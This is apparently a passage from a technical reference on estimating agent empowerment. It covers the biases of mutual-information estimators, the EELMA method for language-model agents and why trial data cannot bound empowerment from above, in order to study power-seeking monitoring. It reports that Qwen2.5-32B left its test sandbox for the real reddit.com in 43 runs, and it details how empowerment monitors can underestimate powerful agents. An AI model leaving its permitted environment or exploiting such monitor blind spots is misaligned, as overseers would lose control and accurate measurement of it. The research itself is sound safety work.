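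With fifty skills, the estimate can't exceed about 5.6 bits, however powerful the agent is. Below that cap it can also be too high, because the search for distinct forecasts tends to favour behaviour whose forecasts wrongly look distinct. Garg and colleagues limit this error with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. They also adapted four older estimators to recorded data. One, based on Barber and Agakov's bound, sat at its maximum of log K almost everywhere, and they described another, based on Donsker–Varadhan, as "virtually unbounded". Their own method gave high values at the junctions of a maze and low values in its dead ends, as expected. They couldn't check these against exact values, because computing the true maximum over all policies is intractable in continuous environments.

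## Bias and variance when the bounds are estimated from samples

The inequalities behind variational estimators hold for exact averages over all possible trials, but a tester can average over only a limited number. The resulting estimate can be wrong on average (*bias*) and can change from one batch of trials to the next (*variance*). Either can push the estimate above the true mutual information, in which case it is not a lower bound.

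Some of this error arises because a critic can memorise the trials it trained on and score them too highly. Evaluating the critic on fresh trials removes this problem, but the difficulties below remain even with fresh trials and a perfect critic.

Suppose an agent in a hall with 1,024 doors chooses each door with equal probability and always ends up in the room it chose. The mutual information between action and result is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. The ideal critic scores each pair of action and result by the logarithm of its *density ratio*, which is how much more often the pair occurs in real trials than when actions and results are shuffled. A matching door and room have a ratio of 1,024, so they score 6.93. A mismatched pair never occurs, so its ideal score is minus infinity, but suppose the network gives it −10. With exact averages, the Donsker–Varadhan bound for this critic is still within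 0.0001 nats of the true value.

### The log K limit

InfoNCE, the quiz in which a critic picks the real action out of K candidates, has a maximum score that doesn't depend on the environment. The real action is one of the K candidates, so its own score is part of the sum in the denominator:

$$\log\frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(a_j,s')}} \;\le\; \log\frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{\frac{1}{K}\,e^{f(a_1,s')}} = \log K$$

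This holds for every round of the quiz, so the average cannot exceed log K either. With 128 candidates, the limit is 7 bits. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, increased the true information in Gaussian data step by step and found that InfoNCE levelled off at this value. Beyond that point, each additional bit of mutual information adds one bit to the error.

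If the tester controls the source distribution, extra candidates need more computation but no extra trials, because each one is only another draw of an action. A billion candidates per result would raise the limit to about 30 bits, but raising it to 100 nats (144 bits) would take about 3 × 10⁴³.

InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information when the mutual information is below the limit, as it did on the two-button machine. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is a lower bound on a different quantity, which they call the K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how well one can tell which of the K positions holds the real action. With a perfect critic, InfoNCE equals this divergence, which is less than the mutual information for every finite K unless both are zero. They conclude that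 InfoNCE should not count as a direct estimate of mutual information.

Their paper also gives an explicit formula for the shortfall, which implies that with four candidates, the estimate of 2 bits of information would average at most 1.19 bits. This limit is too low. In a 2-bit example where four buttons each always light their own lamp, a perfect critic averages 1.32 bits with four candidates and about 1.97 with 64. Both averages are still below 2 bits, so the qualitative result that the estimate falls short holds.

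InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed log K, but they have low variance, and on fresh trials their average never exceeds the true value. Estimators without the log K limit lack one or both of these properties.

### Why a sampled Donsker–Varadhan estimate can be too high

The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts the logarithm of an average over mismatched pairs. Call the exact average Z and the average over a finite sample Ẑ. The sample average is right in expectation, but its logarithm is not. Because the logarithm curves downwards, a low Ẑ reduces it by more than an equally high Ẑ raises it. This is Jensen's inequality:

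$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat{Z}\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Z}\big] = \log Z$$

On average, the estimator therefore subtracts too little, and the estimate is above the Donsker–Varadhan bound for that critic. The bound is below the true mutual information by an amount that depends on how good the critic is. Nobody knows which error is larger in a given case, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound on the mutual information.

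In the hall, a tester draws 100 shuffled pairs of door and room. Each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so there is a 91% chance that none match. In that case the average of the exponentials is e⁻¹⁰, its logarithm is −10, and the estimate is 6.93 + 10 = 16.93 nats, more than twice the true value of 6.93. If exactly one pair matches, the estimate drops to 4.6 nats. No sample of 100 pairs gives the true value, even though the critic is nearly perfect.

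Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed clipping the critic's scores to steady the estimate. Their estimator, SMILE (Smoothed Mutual Information "Lower-bound" Estimator, with the quotation marks in the original), limits scores to between −τ and τ when averaging over mismatched pairs, so that no single pair can dominate. It does not clip the scores of real pairs. Clipping makes the average far less erratic but changes the quantity being averaged. In the hall with τ = 5, it cuts the score of the rare coincidental matches from 6.93 to 5, which shrinks the term to be subtracted and raises the estimate to 8.8 nats, even with unlimited data. In the Gaussian tests of Abdelaleem and colleagues, SMILE began to overestimate when the true information was high.

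### Variance that grows exponentially

The sampled NWJ bound is unbiased, but its variance can be enormous. Song and Ermon assume that the critic is already perfect and ask how much the average over n mismatched pairs still fluctuates. Let r be the true density ratio, P the distribution of real pairs and Q that of mismatched ones. The average of r over Q is exactly 1, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_Q(r) = \mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1 \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}_P[\ln r]} - 1 = e^{I} - 1$$

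The second step uses the fact that weighting Q by r gives P. The inequality is Jensen's again, and the last step is the definition of mutual information in nats. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the variance by n:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{I}_{NWJ}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

The same expression holds for Donsker–Varadhan and MINE in the limit of large n. With n = 10,000 and a true value of 10 nats, the standard deviation is at least about 1.5 nats. At 20 nats (less than 29 bits), it is at least about 220 nats, and reducing it to 1 nat would take almost 500 million pairs. An imperfect critic can have a lower variance, but its bound is looser.

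An estimator with a large variance can still give the same value on most runs. In the hall, a tester who estimates NWJ from 100 mismatched pairs gets 7.93 nats if no pair matches by coincidence, and −2.3 or less otherwise. The average over many runs is the correct 6.93, but 91% of runs overstate the information by one nat. Five runs in a row will all give 7.93 with a probability of about 61%, and a tester could easily mistake that agreement for precision.

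Poole and colleagues tried to balance bias and variance with a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE, controlled by a parameter α between 0 and 1. The limit on the estimate becomes log(K/α), so a smaller α allows higher estimates but increases their variance. They reported that none of their bounds had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

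### Three consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information for most real data, so Song and Ermon tested properties that any correct value must have. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and let Y be the top rows of an image X.

If no rows are visible, X and Y are independent and the estimate should be zero. In the *data processing* test, X is two copies of one image, and Y shows some rows of the first copy and fewer of the second. The second copy adds no information, so the estimate should be the same as for a single copy. In the *additivity* test, X is two unrelated images and Y shows the top rows of both, so the estimate should be double that for one image.

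| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| Generative models | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

The generative method trains separate models of X, of Y and of the pair, and combines their log-probabilities. Its estimate for two images was almost exactly twice its estimate for one, as additivity requires. The three critic-based estimators came close to doubling only when very few rows were visible. With many rows visible, their estimates for two images were about the same as for one.

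The additivity failure is serious for a ceiling on empowerment. If an agent gains control of a second machine, unrelated to the first and just as flexible, its empowerment doubles, but the estimate would barely change if the estimator behaved as these did. The independence failure matters more for a floor on human power, because the estimate can be positive even when a person's actions have no effect.

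### No method can promise more than about 2 ln N

One might hope that a cleverer estimator would avoid all this. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method of a certain kind. Take any procedure that turns N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) into a number, and suppose that this number is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the pair may be. Such a procedure is *distribution-free*. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 96%, the number it produces is no greater than

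$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of X, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on that entropy. If X has an enormous number of possible values, most of them rare, we can construct a second distribution that keeps the most common values and replaces the rare ones with about 34N² equally likely values. A sample of N draws from either distribution will very probably contain no repeats among the values outside the common set. Only the pattern of repeats in a sample carries information about the entropy of an unknown distribution, and that pattern looks the same in both cases. But the second distribution has at most about 68N² values, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²), which is less than 2 ln N + 5. A procedure that gives valid lower bounds must stay below this figure for the second distribution,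 and therefore also for the original, because the samples don't distinguish the two.

With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The theorem contradicts the claim, made in the paper that introduced MINE, that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality, and the corrected bound grows exponentially. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) derived a limit of ln N for KL divergences when both distributions are known only through samples. They named reinforcement learning among the fields where mutual information is large enough for this limit to matter. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the argument to versions of mutual information that replace KL with other divergences.

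The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but an estimator without a guarantee can still return a larger value. To test such estimators, McAllester and Stratos drew pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the exact mutual information. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs and used the true value to choose its settings, which makes every method look better than it would if the true value were unknown. All figures are in nats.

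| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 104.18 |

McAllester and Stratos refer to InfoNCE as contrastive predictive coding (CPC). The last CPC entry is ln 128 to two decimals. The figures for MINE and NWJ come from their best runs, and McAllester and Stratos warn that both estimators were highly unstable and often produced numerical overflow.

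The last column shows the estimator they propose, which trains one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the errors partly cancel, but it is unknown which is larger. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the table, it is slightly too high in the first row and 2 nats too low in the last. On pairs of news articles shuffled to be unrelated, it gave −2.38 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

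The InfoNCE estimate is too low by 1.4 nats in the first row, 13.6 in the second and 101.4 in the third. The shortfall is largest for the most powerful agents, which are the ones a ceiling is meant to constrain. Two agents with 18 and 106 nats of influence would get almost identical estimates. If a tester measured the shortfall on weak agents, where exact values are available, and applied the same correction to strong ones, the corrected estimates would still be far too low. In training, a penalty based on InfoNCE stops working once the estimate is near log K, because gaining more power no longer increases the penalty.

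### What changes when the tester sets the source distribution

The proof of the ln N theorem doesn't apply to laboratory tests of empowerment. It relies on an impostor whose distribution of X differs from the original's. In these tests X is the action sequence, and the tester decides how often the agent takes each one, so the tester already knows the distribution of X and can rule the impostor out. McAllester and Stratos note that bounds tailored to a particular distribution may avoid the limit.

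Barber and Agakov's bound does escape it. It is the entropy of the actions, which the tester can calculate, minus the average loss of a decoder. A sample average estimates that loss well as long as the loss can't be arbitrarily large. McAllester and Stratos give the margin of error: if no loss exceeds F, then with probability 1 − δ the average over N fresh trials is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

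of the true one.

Suppose an agent makes 150 random binary moves and the environment records them all. The actions have an entropy of 104.0 nats. The decoder gives half its probability to the sequence it reads from the record and spreads the other half evenly over all sequences, so its loss never exceeds 104.7 nats. If it is right in all 10,000 fresh trials, its average loss is 0.7 nats and the margin at 99% confidence is 1.7 nats. The agent's empowerment is then at least 101.6 nats. A distribution-free method would need about 10²⁰ trials to certify the same bound.

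A laboratory can therefore prove that an agent is very powerful if it has a good decoder and a source distribution that exercises that power. The log K limit applies only to InfoNCE, and the ln N limit applies when the action probabilities are unknown, as in logs of a deployed agent. Outside those cases, a low estimate comes mainly from the decoder gap or the source gap, and more trials of the same kind may not close either one.

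### Better estimators since 2021

Much of the later work removes one of the defects above. In *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a second function alongside the critic to learn the logarithm that other methods take of a sample average. Without a logarithm around the average, the estimate of the bound is unbiased at any batch size. The bound has no log K limit, and with ideal functions it equals the mutual information. But an unbiased estimate can still be too high in a particular run, as the NWJ estimate is in the hall.

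Ryu and colleagues modify InfoNCE by adding one more possible answer to its classification task, that none of the candidates is real. Ordinary InfoNCE only compares candidates with one another for a given result, so it learns the density ratio up to an unknown factor. The extra answer determines that factor, so the estimate can be the average logarithm of the learned ratio over real pairs, with no second term to subtract. In tests from 2 to 10 bits on Gaussian data, digit images and embeddings of film reviews, their estimator, InfoNCE-anchor, tracked the true value more closely than the other estimators tested.

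Ryu and colleagues present this kind of estimate as a way around the ln N limit. It avoids the limit because it is no longer a lower bound. If the network overestimates the density ratio, the estimate is too high, and no term in the formula offsets the error.

Diffusion-based estimators make a similar trade-off. They gradually add noise to the data, train networks to describe how the noisy distributions change, and add up the squared differences between two such descriptions, one for real pairs and one for mismatched pairs. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that these estimates don't level off at high mutual information as those from critic-based methods do. But their accuracy depends on how well the networks have learned, and network errors can raise or lower the estimate.

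Foresti and colleagues compared older statistical methods, critic-based estimators and the diffusion-based estimator MINDE on synthetic data and on real images with a known amount of dependence built in. Each class did better than all the others in some settings, contrary to the common view that estimators requiring more computation are always better. So a tester can't pick the right estimator without knowing something about the dependence it is supposed to measure. The remaining barriers they list are exponential sample requirements, numerical instability, high intrinsic variance and sensitivity to small amounts of added noise.

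Abdelaleem and colleagues address a different problem, that neural estimators usually give no sign when they fail. They argue that such estimators are reliable when the dependence between two high-dimensional variables runs through a few hidden variables. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of hidden variables, not the size of the raw data. Their protocol stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to detect and correct bias, and reports a confidence interval or flags the result as unreliable. On synthetic data it worked with 500 observed dimensions and as few as 256 samples. It also handled a standard suite of 40 test problems and was the only method in their comparison that reported intervals and flagged bad estimates.

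This is probably the most useful of the recent advances for a developer who wants to know roughly how much influence an agent exerts in ordinary use. It is less useful for detecting rare but large influence. If 500 random trials in the locked corridor never open the door, every subset of the log gives an information estimate of zero, so a check that compares subsets finds no discrepancy.

Better estimators also leave the source gap as it was, because all of them take the action distribution as given.

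## Measured empowerment of language-model agents

Researchers had mostly tested empowerment estimators on mazes, simulated robots and synthetic data. Agents built on language models instead act through text when they read web pages, type into forms and call software tools. Their states and actions are long passages of text, and two passages with the same meaning can be worded quite differently. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced EELMA, which they describe as the first method to estimate effective empowerment from such interactions. On an early project page, *EELMA* (2025), they hoped the work would lead to a practical system for monitoring power-seeking behaviour and an objective for training aligned agents. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

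EELMA measures effective empowerment rather than capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker at a mountain peak. The hiker has high capacity because many trails lead down, but effective empowerment depends on the hiker taking different trails on different occasions. The paper also notes that recent papers do not always distinguish the two. Song and colleagues do, and they name effective empowerment as their core metric.

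### How EELMA scores an action

EELMA needs only a log of what an agent did. It draws triples from the log, each made up of a state S (such as the text of a web page), the action A that the agent took there, and the state S₊ a random number of steps later in the same run. An embedding model turns each part of the triple into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Small trainable networks then compress each list to 32 numbers.

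The method rests on an identity called the chain rule:

$$I(A;S_+\,|\,S) = I(S,A;S_+) - I(S;S_+)$$

The action's share of the information is what the state and action together reveal about the future, minus what the state alone reveals. For example, someone who knows that an agent is on a log-in page can guess roughly where it will be ten steps later. Knowing that the agent has just typed the right password improves the guess, and EELMA counts that improvement as the action's share.

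Two critics learn the two terms. One sees the state and the action, the other sees only the state, and each has to pick out the later state that really followed from a batch of 256, most of which come from other runs. Both train with InfoNCE. The estimate is the average difference between their scores on real triples:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_1(S,A,S_+) - f_2(S,S_+)\big]$$

Averaging over all triples gives one empowerment figure for the agent. A monitor would use the average over triples that share a state, or a state and an action, which gives a figure for that situation or move.

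### Why the difference is not a lower bound

Suppose first that EELMA subtracted one InfoNCE bound from another. Each bound falls short of its own term, by g₁ and g₂, so the result would be

$$I(A;S_+\,|\,S) - g_1 + g_2$$

Underestimating the second term raises the estimate, because that term is subtracted. If state and action together carry 3.5 bits about the future and the state alone carries 3.0, the action's share is 0.5 bits. If the estimates of these two terms fall short by 0.2 and 0.6 bits respectively, their difference is 0.9 bits. With the shortfalls swapped, it is 0.1 bits. The difference between two valid lower bounds can therefore be too high or too low.

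EELMA actually subtracts the critics' raw scores, which adds another error. A fully trained InfoNCE critic gives the logarithm of the density ratio only up to an unknown term. Song and colleagues write these terms as constants C₁ and C₂:

$$f_1 = \log\frac{p(s_+|s,a)}{p(s_+)} - \log C_1, \qquad f_2 = \log\frac{p(s_+|s)}{p(s_+)} - \log C_2$$

The common factor p(s₊) cancels in the subtraction, but log C₂ − log C₁ remains, which Song and colleagues acknowledge as a residual bias. Nothing in the training objective limits its size. Adding 1 to the first critic's score for every candidate that might follow a given state and action changes neither its choice of candidate nor its training loss, but raises the estimate for that state and action by one nat. The offset can also differ between actions. Ordinary InfoNCE avoids this because the same offset appears in its denominator and cancels.

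In an appendix, Song and colleagues call the estimate a variational lower bound. Each InfoNCE objective is such a bound, but the difference of scores is not, so a high EELMA figure doesn't prove that an agent has at least that much influence. It also can't establish the floor on human power, which a true lower bound could do.

### Checks in two small games

Song and colleagues tested the method in two games played through text, with a random goal for each run. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld, in which the agent walks around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks among three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This rule allows 81 configurations.

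The games are small enough to estimate the same quantity by counting how often each later state followed each action. EELMA ranked the states similarly to the count-based estimates, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. States scored low when boxes hemmed the agent in and high when it could push them aside. Moves that changed the position scored higher than illegal moves, which have no effect.

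The counted values, which Song and colleagues call the ground truth, also come from a finite log. If two actions were each taken once at some state and were followed by different outcomes, counting gives one bit of influence even if the difference was due to chance.

They also had another language model rephrase every state, so that one position appeared under many descriptions. Averages from the revised version, in bits, show errors in both directions:

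| Game | Counted | EELMA | EELMA after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.025 |

EELMA's estimate is slightly higher than the counted value in Gridworld and lower in the Tower of Hanoi, where rephrasing the text cuts the estimate to less than a tenth of the counted value. Counting also gives poor estimates on rephrased text (0.011 and 0.082 bits), because it treats each new wording as a new state. Song and colleagues attribute EELMA's drop to rephrasings that did not preserve the disks' positions accurately enough.

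Asking a language model to judge empowerment directly worked worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a definition and a summary of the transitions, produced figures 10 to 25 times too high. However, the prompt put the model at a disadvantage, because it asked for scores from 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as examples of good scores, while the target values were fractions of a bit.

### The gap between use and capacity

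Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment in both games with a maximum computed by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They varied the number of boxes on a 4-by-4 grid from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five. As the puzzles grew, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and their average reward also fell. Because the rules were the same at every size, Song and colleagues attributed the growing gap to a weakness of the agents.

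This maximum is itself an estimate. For the Tower of Hanoi, a program starts from a configuration, makes moves for a random number of steps, and records where it ends up. Blahut–Arimoto then computes the capacity from those records. If an action is a single move, as it is in EELMA, the maximum leaves out most of what planning can achieve. A move takes a disk from one of three rods to one of the other two, so there are six possible moves, and one move can carry at most log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits. An agent that chooses 15 moves in advance can finish in any of the 81 configurations, which gives log₂ 81, about 6.3 bits. A ceiling on empowerment would have to limit this larger figure.

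No such comparison is possible in larger environments, because Blahut–Arimoto cannot solve high-dimensional problems exactly, as Ji and colleagues note in their work on SEE. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use capacity as a metric of AI agency, but their environment is a T-shaped maze with three actions and four possible observations. They compute the capacity from actions to the observations that the agent *anticipates*, using the agent's own model of the maze. They altered that model to create agents with no, intermediate and high agency, and the metric separated the three. This version measures perceived control, because an agent that is wrong about its options would be scored on its mistaken beliefs.

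The clearest sign that EELMA measures use rather than capacity comes from changes to the prompt. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting ("chain of thought"), the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The grid, the boxes and the legal moves stayed the same, so the agent's capacity was unchanged. A tester who left out that one sentence in Gridworld would have measured about a twentieth of the influence the same model had with it. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

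The estimate also depends on the goals the experimenters assign. A competent agent given the same goal in every run would move predictably and score close to zero, while random goals make its moves vary. For the web tests, Song and colleagues added goals written by a language model to make the runs more diverse.

### Does the score track performance?

Song and colleagues propose EELMA mainly as a way to evaluate agents without designing tasks and scoring rules for them. They adapt a theorem by Myers and colleagues, which relates effective empowerment to J, the reward an agent collects averaged over randomly drawn goals, plus a bonus for varied behaviour:

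$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

Here β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions over worse ones. The theorem holds for long horizons and assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the expected reward. Under these assumptions, an agent with high effective empowerment must also do well on average. The inequality holds in only one direction, so an agent can do well with low effective empowerment.

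In the games, the estimate rose and fell with average reward across prompts, memory lengths and models. Song and colleagues then tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a GitLab code repository and a Reddit forum. They measured performance by discounted reward, which is lower the more steps an agent takes to finish. In the first version of the paper, they reported correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between the estimate and discounted reward in three of the four domains, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3.

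The revised version adds Qwen2.5-32B and pools all 16 combinations of model and domain, which gives a rank correlation of 0.39 between estimate and reward. If the two were unrelated, 16 independent pairs would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in seven. Pooling may hide a closer relation within each domain, because the domains differ in difficulty. EELMA's estimate still correlated more strongly with reward than five simpler statistics did, including the variety of the agent's actions (0.09) and the share of states it visited (−0.04).

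The figures for the Reddit site show how far the estimate can be trusted for ranking:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 |

Of the three models, GPT-4o has the highest EELMA estimate of empowerment and also earned the highest discounted reward. But o3 has the lowest estimate, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's, even though it completed the most tasks, more than three times as many as GPT-4o-mini.

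In the Shopping domain, the estimate was unrelated to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on reasoning about prices, so better control of the website does not help. The three models in the first version also completed similar numbers of tasks there (29, 24 and 28 of 187), leaving little difference in performance for the estimate to correlate with.

Qwen2.5-32B left the sandbox in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, most often for the real reddit.com, and this inflated its empowerment score. Song and colleagues attribute the behaviour to confusion between the copy of the site and the original. The inflated score overstates the model's competence at the assigned tasks, but it would be useful for safety monitoring, because an agent on the open internet does have more futures available than one that stays in the test site.

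Finally, Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and can use software tools to change their orders or bookings. Models with higher empowerment estimates performed better in the airline domain but worse in the retail domain. In retail, all the models were close to the lowest possible performance, and the smaller ones produced a greater variety of invalid actions without completing more tasks. Pooling the six results gives a rank correlation of 0.71, which they call descriptive only.

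These results support using the estimate only to compare agents that have the same goals on the same site and can complete some of the tasks. Even then, large differences are safer to trust than small ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most failed more than four-fifths of the web tasks, so the tests don't establish how the estimate behaves for agents that rarely fail.

### Logging in

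The study most relevant to the safety motive used a modified version of the shop's administration panel. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically, but in this version the agent had to find a page that listed usernames and passwords, go back and type them in. It received no reward for doing so. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20.

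Song and colleagues averaged scores first within each run and then across runs, which gave 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. Averaged over individual actions, the scores were 0.365 and −0.127. So EELMA's scores were higher, on average, when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although EELMA had no prior information that passwords mattered.

The negative scores are a sign of estimation error. The log ratio of p(s₊|s,a) to p(s₊|s) can be negative for a single outcome, but its average over everything that may follow the action can't be. That average is the KL divergence between the distribution of futures given the action and the distribution of futures in general. An invalid password that changes nothing should score zero or slightly more, so the action-level average of −0.127 bits is too low by at least 0.127 bits, about a third of the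 score for valid entries. Song and colleagues attribute negative values to finite samples and approximation error, and advise relying on comparisons between scores in settings where the estimator tracks the ground truth. Comparisons are safer only if the error is similar for both scores, and it may differ from one action to another.

Valid usernames averaged 0.448 bits and valid passwords only 0.210, although a username doesn't log the agent in without the password. One possible reason is that mutual information estimated from logs reflects association as well as effect. An agent that has found the right username has usually found the password too, so the username predicts a successful log-in even though entering the password causes it. A person reviewing a flagged action should therefore also read the steps around it. These figures are averages, so anyone building a monitor that flags single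 actions would also need to know how much the individual scores overlap.

Song and colleagues recommend EELMA for "preliminary screening" and don't claim that it can serve as a limit on power. They say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power. They also point out that more options don't always mean more power, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a negotiation than several poor ones, and that the metric doesn't capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

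For setting a ceiling on empowerment, the unsuccessful agents are the most informative. GPT-4o-mini was tested in the same environment as GPT-4o, with the same page of passwords and the same panel behind the log-in form, but its 182 logs contain no successful log-in for EELMA to score. As with the locked door, a tester who had tried only GPT-4o-mini would have had no record of the influence an agent gains from one correct password.

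## Why test data alone cannot bound empowerment from above

A long record of uneventful trials cannot give an upper bound on empowerment unless the trials cover a large share of the action sequences available to the agent or the tester also knows something about the environment.

### Untried actions

The derivation that follows is original to this reference. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, with |A| possible action sequences and |S| possible end states. A tester tries N different sequences, and all of them lead to the same state. Perhaps the remaining |A| − N sequences lead there too, in which case empowerment is zero. But perhaps each of them leads to a different new state, until the environment runs out of states. In that case the agent can reach min(|A| − N + 1, |S|) end states. The test results are identical in the two environments, so any procedure that computes an upper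 bound U from them must return the same number in both. To be valid in the second environment, that number must satisfy

$$U \;\ge\; \log_2 \min\big(|A| - N + 1,\; |S|\big)$$

In the locked corridor, the agent has 1,048,576 sequences of 20 binary moves and 1,025 possible end states. After 500 failed trials, the smaller of the two numbers is still 1,025, so the bound is still 10.0 bits. A tester who didn't know how many rooms there were would have started with a bound of 20 bits and lowered it only to 19.9993. The 10.0-bit bound comes from the floor plan, and trials can't improve on it until fewer than 1,024 sequences remain untried. Even if the corridor had no door, the tester would have to try all but 31 of the sequences to prove that the agent meets a 5-bit ceiling.

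Accepting a small risk of error reduces the number of trials needed. If empowerment exceeds 5 bits, there are at least 33 end states, so at least 32 sequences must lead somewhere other than the corridor. A tester who picks N different sequences at random misses all 32 with probability at most (1 − N/|A|)³², which falls to 1% at about 141,000 trials. That is 13% of all sequences, and the percentage stays the same as the sequences get longer. With 30 moves instead of 20, the tester needs 144 million trials.

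The 500 failures show, with 95% confidence, that random play opens the door in fewer than 0.6% of trials. This bound applies only to random play, whereas the source distribution that attains empowerment concentrates on the sequences that work, however few there are. A tester who thought hidden doors unlikely to begin with can reasonably think them less likely after 500 failures. But that conclusion depends partly on the tester's initial opinion, and someone with a different opinion need not accept it.

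The closest published result concerns eavesdropping. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies *maximal leakage*, a measure of how much a system's visible behaviour Y gives away about a secret X. For finite sets it is

$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Y) = \log \sum_y \max_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(y|x)$$

This is never less than the mutual information. In the corridor, with actions as X and end states as Y, it equals log₂(1025), the agent's empowerment. Like empowerment, it gives full weight to inputs that rarely occur. The paper proves that no finite number of samples can guarantee a usefully accurate estimate for every distribution, because an input too rare to appear in the sample can still change the true value.

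A finite number of trials is enough if every input that occurs has a probability of at least some known θ, but the number grows as θ shrinks. The paper gives a formula for how many trials are enough to avoid underestimating the leakage by more than a chosen amount. For random play in the corridor, with an allowance of one bit and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1.6 billion trials. This is far more than 141,000 because the formula doesn't assume that the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, a sequence that ended in the corridor once may end somewhere else the next time. The paper advises engineers to build systems they can analyse rather than systems with complicated rules that they only believe to be secure.

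### Bounding one policy at a time

Effective empowerment is easier to bound because it depends only on the policy an agent actually follows. It is a difference of two entropies:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A)$$

The first term measures how varied the end states are, and the second measures how much of that variety comes from noise rather than from the actions. An upper bound on the difference needs an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second.

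The first term, the entropy H(S′), is easy to bound from above. The tester trains a model q to predict end states and averages its loss, −log q(s′), over fresh trials. The expected loss is the *cross-entropy*, which is never less than H(S′). As with a decoder's loss, the sample average estimates it well if the loss is capped.

Suppose the model for the corridor assigns 99% probability to staying in the corridor and spreads the other 1% evenly over the 1,024 rooms. Its loss is 0.0145 bits when the agent stays in the corridor and 16.6 bits when it reaches a room. After 500 random trials that never open the door, the average loss is 0.0145 bits and the margin of error at 99% confidence is 1.21 bits. The second term, the noise, can't be negative, so the tester can safely set it to zero. The result is a valid upper bound of about 1.2 bits on the information under random play. This is well below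 the 5-bit ceiling, but the agent's empowerment is 10 bits. A valid upper bound for one policy can therefore lead a tester to pass an agent whose empowerment is above the ceiling.

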